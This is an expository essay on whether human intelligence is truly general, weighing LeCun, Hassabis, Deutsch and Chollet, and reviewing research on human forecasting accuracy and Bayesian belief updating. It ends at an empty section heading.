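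If the definition counted only agents that actually exist, something could meet it, such as a system with the combined abilities of every animal, person and machine on Earth. But your own generality would then fall whenever someone trained a program to do something new, even though you hadn't changed, and an agent alone in the universe would be fully general however little it could learn. So the definition measures whether anything else can learn something that you can't. Yampolskiy more or less accepts this, since he concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. His proof therefore supports only the undisputed claim that humans are not superintelligent.

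### Counting functions

LeCun's more mathematical argument also starts from the optic nerve. It treats each of the nerve's million fibres as either on or off. Recognising a pattern such as a face then amounts to answering yes or no for every possible combination of signals, so each recognition task is a yes/no function of a million bits. In AI Podcast Clips, LeCun put the number of these functions at 2^1,000,000 and said that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them, which makes us "ridiculously specialized".

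That figure is the number of input combinations, not the number of functions. A function can give either of two outputs for each combination, so n input bits allow 2^(2^n) functions, which is 4 for one bit, 16 for two and 256 for three. For a million bits, the exponent has 301,030 digits. The correction strengthens LeCun's argument. He returned to the argument in December 2025, during the dispute with Hassabis, and compared the number of possible functions with the number a brain's connections could specify.

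If a brain has 100 trillion connections and 32 bits are enough to describe each one, the full description takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains of this kind. Each brain computes one function if we fix how the signals go in and how the yes/no answer comes out. Once there are 52 yes/no inputs, there are more possible functions than possible brains, so there are some functions of 52 inputs that no brain of this size can compute.

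The same reasoning applies to any physical computer. If its program and memory hold B bits in total, it has at most 2^B possible settings, so it can't be general in this sense once 2^n is larger than B.

| System | Bits available | Number of inputs at which some functions are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, on the assumptions above | 3.2 × 10^15 | 52 |
| Data centre with 12.5 exabytes of storage | 10^20 | 67 |
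| Computer that stores one bit in every atom of the observable universe | about 10^80 | 266 |

By LeCun's standard, a computer the size of the observable universe would also be ridiculously specialised, because it couldn't cover all the functions of 266 binary inputs, let alone a million. LeCun can accept this, but then his argument gives no reason to call humans in particular specialised, since even the difference between a person and a pocket calculator is negligible compared with the 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions of a million inputs.

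Almost all of these functions would also make worthless tasks. Each is a table of random answers that no shorter rule can reproduce, and for a million bits of input the table has 2^1,000,000 rows. Nobody could write down such a task, and nobody would want it done. The Poggio Lab at MIT argues that the functions we aim to learn are ones that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and that such functions are built up from simple parts. Yampolskiy quotes a similar point from the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, that the laws of physics favour exceptionally simple probability distributions. The share of functions with this kind of structure that people can learn would be informative, but LeCun's count doesn't measure it, because it treats every function alike, as the no-free-lunch theorem does.

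### Humans as the standard example

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that their opponents reason in a circle, defining generality by what humans can do and then presenting humanity as the perfect example of it. They apply this objection to both the claim that an educated adult can do many different things and the claim that humans can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess.

Some philosophers and scientists start from the view that humans have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a 2026 comment in *Nature* that calls humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence". A pocket calculator, by contrast, lacks general intelligence despite being superhuman at calculation. The comment's standard doesn't require mastery of everything, since, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains the view, no individual can do every cognitive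 task.

Starting from an example is not circular if we can then say what it is an example of. We learn the word "bird" from sparrows and pigeons, and can later discover that penguins are birds too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes general intelligence without mentioning humans, as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. A person clearly has more of this ability than a calculator, and some future machine might have more than a person. So the appeal to examples is a fair defence of calling humans general in the everyday sense, but it can't show how humans compare with other possible minds, which is the comparison that interests LeCun.

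### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis claims that human intelligence is general in a stronger sense than the everyday one. He relies on the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that Turing introduced in 1936. It follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is written on their tape. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can follow the same kind of rules, and so can carry out any computation.

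Hassabis wrote on X that brains and AI foundation models are "approximate Turing Machines", and that such an architecture can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He calls this capacity general intelligence and distinguishes it from universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. Elon Musk has made the same reply to LeCun, according to Goldfeder and colleagues.

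The weak point is the word "learn", because running a program is different from finding one, and extra time doesn't remove that difference. A home computer from the 1980s would also be universal in Turing's sense if we gave it unlimited storage, but it does nothing useful until someone writes a program for it. If the brain works like a computer program, Legg's result applies to it, so there are computable sequences that it would never learn to predict, however much data it saw. It could still produce such a sequence if someone else supplied the instructions. Hassabis can therefore say that people can run any program, but very unintelligent machines also have this ability.

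### Explanation and abstraction

The physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people, unlike an old home computer, are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone could explain. He reasons that a being that understood things forever closed to us would need a brain that could run programs ours can't. But all universal computers can run the same programs, so such a being could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can increase both with technology.

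*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes a related argument based on abstraction. When a system is too complicated to hold in mind, people group its parts and reason about the groups. A long series of chess moves becomes a strategy, and a mass of traders becomes a market. These groups follow different rules from their parts, as a ball does from its particles, but people master those rules too. If everything in the world can be described as a mathematical object, and people can model any mathematical object, then they can understand any system. The essay concedes that some systems may be too large for our working memory, but treats this as a quantitative limit that pen and paper can ease.

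Both arguments explain how a species with a small working memory came to understand stars and genes, which LeCun's examples do not. Neither proves that we can understand everything. There are more mathematical objects than finite descriptions, so nobody can model each one individually, and the claim must be limited to objects that someone could describe. Abstraction also helps only where a simpler description exists, and a table of random answers doesn't have one.

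Deutsch's argument has a gap similar to Hassabis's. You could carry out every step of a strong chess program by hand, over many years, without understanding why any of its moves was good. So being able to run any program doesn't guarantee being able to understand what its designer understood. Deutsch also needs the claim that the human way of inventing explanations would eventually reach any explanation there is. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from anything Turing proved.

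### Finite time, memory and attention

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately universal in Turing's sense, but think it wouldn't matter if they were, because people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. As LeCun tells it in *Learning Abstractions*, they reasoned that you can solve any problem if you can express it as a search and can recognise a solution when you see one. This is right in principle, but the search can take too long. A travelling salesman with 20 cities to visit has about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs almost two years to go through them. With 30 cities it needs about 140 trillion years. Better methods are much faster because they exploit the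 structure of the problem. A mind with limited time needs such shortcuts, and each shortcut suits some problems better than others.

People also think slowly. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with up to 20 yes/no questions. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million things, so a player who takes a few seconds to choose one is thinking at roughly 10 bits per second. At that rate, a hundred years of nonstop thinking comes to about 4 gigabytes.

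This rejoinder shows that being able to compute anything given unlimited time doesn't mean being able to do anything. It doesn't show that people can do only a few things, or that what they can do is less varied than what a machine could do with the same resources. To show that, we would have to compare people and machines on problems that can be solved within a stated resource limit, and the fraction of all possible problems that people can solve would no longer be relevant.

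### Writing, tools and culture

Several of the replies above depended on a pencil, a ruler or a computer. Writing lets people store far more than they can keep in mind, and instruments let them detect what they can't sense. Through culture, people can also use methods that few of them would have invented alone, such as long multiplication, which most children can learn.

It matters which of these we count. Yampolskiy excludes computers, and most people would agree that copying an engine's moves doesn't make you a chess grandmaster. But excluding everything people get from outside their own heads would also rule out language and number words, and no adult human has ever lived without any culture. It seems reasonable to credit a person with the result when the tool only stores or displays what the person works out, as paper does. When the tool produces the answer and the person copies it, the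 credit belongs mostly to the tool and whoever designed it. Many cases fall in between, such as a scientist who writes a program to analyse data and then has to decide whether to believe the output.

Hassabis's examples depend on culture. No single person could design and build a 747, and modern science is the work of many people over many generations. These examples are better evidence that humanity is general than that one brain is. Still, each contributor had much the same kind of brain, and one who learned aerodynamics could probably have learned accountancy instead. Yampolskiy notes that it is hard to copy one person's skills into another, whereas a single AI could in theory combine the skills of many programs. He thinks such a system would already beat any individual on average, but perhaps not humanity as a single agent.

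A fair comparison must also give both sides similar help. An AI that can run code and search the web is not taking the same test as a person with only a pencil. Majumdar's requirement to state a resource budget covers this if the budget lists tools as well as time.

### The g factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, to describe a pattern in test scores that can look like evidence that the human mind is general-purpose. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing patterns of shapes. Charles Spearman reported this tendency in 1904. Factor analysis, a statistical method, can summarise it as a single number for each person, which psychologists call the g factor.

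The g factor describes differences between people, not how much people in general can do. If four people score 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 100 on one test and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on another, their scores are perfectly correlated, so the group has a g factor even though all four did very badly on both tests. Another group might score 90, 95, 90 and 95 on the first test and 90, 90, 95 and 95 on the second. Unlike the first group, these people have some claim to broad ability because they all did very well on both tests, but their scores are uncorrelated, so the group has no g factor.

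Chollet points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can perform, because there would be no point in including others. A test on which everyone scores zero can't correlate with any other test, so Spearman would have found the same general factor, g, however many tasks are beyond human ability.

Chollet compares g with physical fitness. If we tested many people on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball, we would expect the results to rise together, and we could call the shared element a fitness factor. This factor would not imply that fit people can cope with any physical environment, since nobody could survive on the surface of Venus. Chollet is nonetheless impressed by how far people have gone beyond the conditions in which they evolved. Bodies that evolved for running on the East African savanna can climb Everest and swim the English Channel, and minds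 that evolved alongside them can learn the piano and linear algebra.

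## How accurately people forecast events

Premise 2 of the critics' argument is that people predict badly. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested one version of this claim by asking people to give probabilities for public events, such as elections, wars and price rises, and comparing their answers with what happened. These tests leave out most of what LeCun means by prediction, such as knowing where a falling cup will land.

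### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance on a day that stays dry may have judged the probability correctly. Researchers therefore average scores over many forecasts, usually with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. The score for each forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

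Forecasters get the lowest average squared error by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Suppose many events each have a 70% chance of happening. If you say 70% every time, your average will be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If you say 90%, it will be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if you had said 50% every time, even though you picked the likelier outcome for every event.

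To score well, a forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination, which some researchers call resolution, means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) illustrate the difference with rain in New York City, which falls on about 121 days a year. A forecaster who gives a 33% chance of rain every day has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

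Discrimination improves a forecaster's score even when calibration is already perfect. In a simplified example with 100 wet days out of 300, a forecaster who says "one in three" every day scores 0.222. A second forecaster says 80% on 100 of the days, 80 of which turn out wet, and 10% on the other 200, 20 of which turn out wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.113.

### Tetlock's experts

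The best-known evidence that people forecast badly comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. He published the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins's account of the study, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, a question might ask whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Accounts of the study put the number of predictions at either about 28,000 or 82,361, probably because the larger figure counts each of the three outcomes separately.

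According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert in Tetlock's study was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. The popular summary is that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The chimpanzee represents chance, which some people can't beat, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *How to see the future and know it when you see it*.

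The chimp baseline in Tetlock's study is harder to beat than it sounds. It gives each of three possible outcomes a probability of one third, so it is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one outcome in three happens. Its Brier score is 0.22 per outcome, where lower is better. Picking one outcome at random with complete certainty would be wrong two times in three and score 0.44 on average. Experts who know something about the subject can still score worse than the baseline if they are overconfident.

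Tetlock's experts could tell likely events from unlikely ones better than chance, but much of their error came from overconfidence. A review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Gardner, reports that about 27% of the events they called sure things did not happen, while about 15% of those they gave little or no chance did. An outcome picked at random would have happened 33% of the time. If we count a "sure thing" as a 100% forecast, these forecasts scored 0.27. The experts could have improved that to 0.20 by saying 73%, the share of sure things that did happen.

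In Tetlock's book, experts answering questions outside their own field, whom he calls dilettantes, forecast about as well as the specialists. Undergraduates who had read only short briefings did considerably worse than both. Some knowledge of world affairs helped, but specialist knowledge added very little. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes that experts forecast badly but other people forecast worse, which is not the lesson usually drawn from the study.

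The experts did much worse against statistical methods than against chance. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes a graph from the book in which every group of experts did worse than even simple extrapolation of each country's recent trend. More elaborate statistical models did better still.

The average also combines two kinds of expert, whom Tetlock called foxes and hedgehogs after an old saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. Foxes forecast better. They combine many sources, distrust grand theories and doubt their own ability to predict, whereas hedgehogs confidently apply one grand theory to everything. Experts who strongly preferred definite answers, as hedgehogs tend to, were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field.

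Tetlock himself has warned against reading too much into the study. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the study gave participants little reason to do their best. Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity to persuade them to take part, so there were no public winners or losers. The study measured how experts forecast when little depended on the result, and left open how well people could forecast if they had more reason to try.

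### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament to find out. Five university-based groups competed to forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year.

The project also included experiments, and *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, whom the researchers randomly assigned to different kinds of training and ways of working. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone and others in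 online teams, where they shared news and criticised each other's reasoning.

At the end of the year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of the 12 groups, about the top 2% overall. They called these 60 people superforecasters and put them into five elite teams. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that were open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues score on a scale from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

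| Forecasters | First week of the question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the small differences in accuracy may not mean much, but the large ones are clear. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in its last week, when much more was known.

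Ordinary participants also showed some skill. Kokotajlo reports that giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53 on the second year's questions, or about 0.27 on the scale used here, and that most forecasters did significantly better. They were generally well calibrated, except when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% made early in the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time. Mellers and colleagues compare the forecasters, who received regular scores, with weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also get quick, clear feedback and are also well calibrated.

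As a group, the superforecasters showed no sign of falling back towards the average in their second year, as they should have if their first-year scores had been due only to luck. They had also moved into elite teams, which probably improved their forecasts and could have offset some loss of luck. But skill must account for much of their success, since Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next.

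They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year, while members of ordinary teams averaged 1.6. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) links accuracy in the tournament to time spent and frequent revision, as well as to reasoning ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. An average person with as much free time might therefore close some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

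### Training, teams and averages

Tetlock and colleagues credit training and teamwork with improving accuracy by roughly 10% each. The effect of training lasted, and *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) puts it at between 6% and 11% in each year of the tournament, a large gain for a course that takes less than an hour. At least some of the untrained forecasters' errors came from not knowing a few simple methods.

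The biggest single gain, about 35%, came from combining forecasts with the project's algorithm instead of taking a plain average. The algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result further from 50%. A weighted average of 70%, for instance, might become 90%.

This last step makes sense because forecasters can have different evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone who had both pieces should be at about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. The less information forecasters share, the more their average needs this correction. The superforecaster teams needed no correction because their members had already discussed nearly everything they knew.

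The project's best algorithms gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. They beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. The winning forecasts came from selected people, cooperation and statistics together, rather than from any single participant.

### How far ahead superforecasters can see

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and others, 2015) reports further results. According to the Hindustan Times's summary of one of them, superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. That result covers only this ability, known as discrimination. Kokotajlo quotes a different comparison from Tetlock and Gardner's book, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more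 accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

Neither comparison covers forecasts very far into the future. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and Kokotajlo notes that political events seem much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years out. Good results on these questions therefore don't refute Chollet's complaint that people are bad at planning more than a few years ahead.

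The project's success also encouraged the claim that skilled amateurs generally beat experts. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that the project outperformed a prediction market of intelligence analysts with classified information by 25 or 30 percent. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* is more sceptical of such comparisons. It found only one study, still unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage in that study was about 3%.

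### Social scientists and social change

Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment volunteers mostly forecast single events. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, tested whether social scientists could predict gradual change in the things they study. It gave 86 teams about three years of monthly US data on up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The teams then forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Six months later, 120 teams made forecasts with newer data in a second tournament.

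The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of three simple statistical methods. One used the historical average, one added random changes like those in the past to the latest value, and one extended a straight-line trend. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures, people's explicit beliefs about gender and careers. In the second, they did so on five, but their forecasts of political polarisation had about twice the error of the straight-line method.

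A sample of 802 members of the public also made forecasts in the first tournament. The scientists did better than the public on four measures, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the other eight.

Beating all three methods at once is a demanding test, because nobody knew beforehand which would do best. The scientists did better than the average of the three on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. Social trends were also unusually hard to forecast in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, although this affected the simple methods too.

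Scientists were more accurate when they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. But only one of the top teams from the first tournament was among the winners of the second, so the evidence of lasting skill is much weaker than it was for the superforecasters. Specialist knowledge again helped somewhat, but usually not enough to beat a basic extrapolation by much.

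### Poor compared with what?

A forecaster can score badly because of poor judgement or because the events were hard to predict. Even the best possible forecaster of a fair coin gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. We can't tell from a score of 0.21 on political questions alone whether the forecaster did as well as anyone could have or missed what was obvious to others.

One question in the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, based on how often such clashes had occurred in four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. The trained teams had probably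 reasoned better, which led them to give a low probability to an event that then happened.

Other errors are avoidable. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues report that over half of the improvement from training, teams and elite teams came from a reduction in noise, meaning scatter in people's forecasts that is unrelated to the event. If you say 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, at least one answer is wrong, and you could improve on average without new information. The gap in error between untrained people and superforecasters is therefore a minimum for how much error was avoidable, because it excludes any avoidable error the superforecasters still had.

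Whether an event is predictable also depends on the information and computing power available. The fisherman's crewmates might have seen the attack coming a minute before it happened, but no reader of newspapers could have predicted it in September. In some systems, small differences grow so quickly that better information helps forecasts only up to a point in the future, which is why weather forecasts become useless about 15 days ahead. Nobody has worked out a similar limit for politics, and Mellers and colleagues concede that they don't know how close their best forecasters came to it.

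### The dispute over room at the top

Goel, Reeves and colleagues gave some reason to think that the limit is close. They compared very simple models with prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast. Markets should be hard to beat, since anyone with a better forecast can make money by betting on it, which corrects the price.

Their football model used three numbers: the home team's average advantage and each team's recent record. It started from a 58% chance of a home win and added half the difference between the two teams' winning percentages. If the home team had won 10 of its last 16 games and the visitors 6 of theirs, the model gave the home team a 70.5% chance of winning. The film model used the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches for the film. The baseline used none of these details and made the same prediction every time.

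| Method | Typical error in the final margin of a football game | Typical error in a film's opening revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction every time | 14.5 points | factor of 6.7 |
| Simple model | 13.7 points | factor of 2.0 |
| Market | 13.3 points | factor of 1.9 |

For football, the betting market's error was only about 3% smaller than the simple model's. For films, where the researchers measured error on a logarithmic scale, it was about 6% smaller. A few facts accounted for nearly all the accuracy anyone achieved. Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers, still argues that people may be near the limit of possible accuracy.

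The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that sport is a misleading example. Leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep teams evenly matched, because people wouldn't watch a sport with a predictable winner. In football, knowing how good the two teams are cuts the error by 0.8 points, and using the market instead of the simple model cuts it by another 0.4. Alexander thinks the second reduction, half the size of the first, is a large improvement for such a difficult subject.

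Goel and colleagues had already addressed part of this reply by repeating the test on games between a winning team and a losing one, where the market still had only a small advantage over the simple model. Alexander's comparison also works less well for films. On the logarithmic scale, using screens and searches reduced the error by 1.21, and the market reduced it by a further 0.04, about a thirtieth as much.

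But a small difference between two methods doesn't show that both are near the limit of possible accuracy, because both may lack the same information. The film market's forecasts were still off by a factor of about two on the day before release. Some of that error may be unavoidable, but the study doesn't show how much.

Politics is easier to forecast than sport. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, compared with 0.04 for the football market. Alexander notes that some political questions are very easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The larger margin does not establish whether the forecasters missed anything they could have predicted.

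Alexander estimates how much forecasting could still improve, using a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional superforecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He makes three guesses at the highest achievable score, each assuming that the next advance will be as big as an earlier one. His guess is 56 if it matches the step from simple models to markets, 65 if it matches the step from professional superforecasters to the best team, and 85 if it matches how far chess programs have surpassed grandmasters. If a market gives 50% to an event that will happen, forecasters at these three levels would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

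These numbers are very rough. Alexander calls some of his inputs napkin maths, admits to relying on AI for parts of the calculation, and treats the exercise as a way to start a discussion. None of the three comparisons measures how predictable world events are, but they make it plausible that some room for improvement remains, though not an enormous amount. In September 2026, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, which also suggests that it is possible to forecast better than the people who entered, though they were not necessarily the best in the world.

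### What the record means for premise 2

Typical people have taken part in few of these tests. Tetlock studied experts, and the Good Judgment Project required a bachelor's degree and two hours of preliminary tests, so even its weakest groups didn't represent the general public. The closest to a representative sample is the 802 people in the first social change tournament, whose combined forecasts were about as accurate as the scientists'. It's reasonable to think that most people forecast world events badly without practice, but the evidence for this is limited, despite the fame of the comparison with a dart-throwing chimp.

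Premise 2 is right about experts if they are compared with a simple statistical rule, but mostly wrong if they are compared with chance. Losing to a simple rule reflects badly on experts, but the rule needs a series of past data and someone to choose it. Events such as the Syrian civil war happen only once, and the Good Judgment Project had no statistical model for most of its questions. Its volunteers still gave useful probabilities for hundreds of them, on subjects from oil prices to naval clashes. This counts in favour of human generality, even where the forecasts were mediocre.

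The best forecasters are a counterexample to premise 2 unless "well" means close to perfect, and nobody knows what a perfect forecaster would score on these questions. These forecasters have the same kind of brain as everyone else, so poor forecasting can't be a fixed property of human minds. Organised groups do better still, partly because algorithms combine their answers. A critic could exclude the groups' results by counting those algorithms as outside help, but would still have to explain the superforecasters' results.

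## How people revise their beliefs when evidence arrives

Belief updating is the part of prediction in which people already have an opinion and must decide how much new evidence should change it. Nobody knows the right probability for a real political event, so psychologists test belief updating by asking about chips or balls drawn from a bag, where the right probability can be calculated.

### Bayes' rule and two classic problems

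Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a rash is three times as common in people with a disease as in people without it, finding the rash triples the odds of the disease.

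In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards asked people about two bags of poker chips. One holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

In one experiment, a bag is equally likely to hold 70% red chips and 30% blue, or the reverse. People see eight red and four blue chips drawn, each replaced before the next draw, and estimate the probability that the bag is mostly red. The odds start at 1. Each red chip multiplies them by 7/3 and each blue chip by 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The other four red chips raise the odds to (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6, which is a probability of 97%. People typically say 70% to 80%. An answer of 75% means odds of 3, only slightly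 more than a single red chip would justify. Edwards called this tendency to revise too little "conservatism".

In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a taxi hits someone at night and drives away. In this city 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests show that the witness gets each colour right 80% of the time. The odds that it was blue start at 15/85. The witness is four times as likely to say "blue" about a blue taxi as about a green one, so the odds rise to 60/85. That is a probability of 41%, so the taxi was probably green. Many people answer 80%, which ignores how rare blue taxis are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

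### Too little and too much

People revise their beliefs too little in the bag problem and too much in the taxi problem. Moving from 15% to 80% in the taxi problem would be right only if the witness's report had a likelihood ratio of about 23 instead of 4. Advice to react more strongly to evidence would therefore improve answers to the bag problem but worsen answers to the taxi problem.

One formula can produce both errors. The economist Daniel Benjamin used it in a 2019 review of research on probabilistic reasoning:

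odds after = (odds before)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

A perfect reasoner has a = b = 1. Someone with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7 gives too little weight to both the base rate and the evidence, and would answer 91% in the bag problem, which is too low, and 65% in the taxi problem, which is too high. The bag problem can't show neglect of the base rate, because its starting odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1.

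People also differ in how they weigh new evidence against what they already know. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed experiments in which students saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and had to say which cage it was. In one version, two-thirds of the balls in cage A carried the letter N, and half of those in cage B did. Suppose there was a one-in-three chance that cage A was in use, and four of the six balls drawn carried an N. The share of N balls in the sample matches cage A exactly, but cage B is still more likely, at 59%. Someone who judges by resemblance will choose A. Among 79 students in Wisconsin, the researchers' model classed about a third as balancing the starting odds and the evidence correctly. The rest fell into two groups, one leaning too heavily on the starting odds and the other on the sample.

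These students made the best choice about 82% of the time, and most of their mistakes came when the two cages were almost equally likely. Their chance of naming the right cage was therefore 96.5% of a perfect reasoner's. This measure overstates people's ability, because even guessing scores well on it. In a similar experiment in California, a perfect reasoner would have named the right cage 70% of the time and a coin toss 50%, so a coin toss would have scored 71%. The Californian students scored 93%, which means they were right about 65% of the time, three-quarters of the way from guessing to perfect reasoning.

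### Weak and strong evidence

Benjamin's review concluded that people under-react to evidence far more often than they over-react. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed a gap in the research behind this conclusion. The review lists over 500 versions of the simplest kind of experiment, from 21 papers, and none used evidence so weak that a perfect reasoner would move from 50% to less than 60%.

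Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths, always starting from 50%. People over-reacted when the right answer was below 60% and under-reacted when it was above about 67%. They treated the very weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers, and it implies averages of roughly this kind:

| Right answer | Average answer implied by the curve |
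|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

One possible explanation is that people overestimate the strength of weak evidence and underestimate that of strong evidence because they perceive it only vaguely. If you can't tell how heavy a parcel is, it makes sense to guess close to the weight of a typical one, so you will overestimate light parcels and underestimate heavy ones. In keeping with this explanation, participants whose perception of the evidence varied more made larger errors in both directions, as did those who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning.

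The curve accounts for only part of the two classic errors. It implies an answer of about 90% for a single piece of evidence that justifies 97%, well above what people say about Edwards's bags. Some of that gap may come from the evidence arriving as 12 separate chips, since Augenblick and colleagues also found that people give too little weight to the number of signals. The taxi witness's evidence is fairly strong, so the curve implies that people should slightly under-react to it. They would answer 35% if they used the base rate correctly, so an answer of 80% must come from neglecting the base rate.

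Nobody knows the right probabilities outside the laboratory, so Augenblick and colleagues used a test that works without them. Suppose you estimate the chance that two fair coins will both land heads. You start at 25%, and after seeing the first coin you move to either 50% or 0%. The square of this change is 0.0625 either way. Your uncertainty, measured as the probability times one minus the probability, falls from 0.1875 to an average of 0.125, also a drop of 0.0625. For a perfect reasoner, the two quantities are always equal on average. For someone who over-reacts, the average squared change is larger than the average drop in uncertainty.

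The researchers applied this test to over 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and over 4 million daily prices of stock-index options, which are bets on where the stock market will be on a given date. Prices moved too much long before the outcome, when each day's news is weak evidence, and tended to move too little shortly before it, when news is strong evidence. Prices are an imperfect record of belief because they also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, but these results suggest that the laboratory pattern persists when people have money at stake.

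### Revisions in a forecasting tournament

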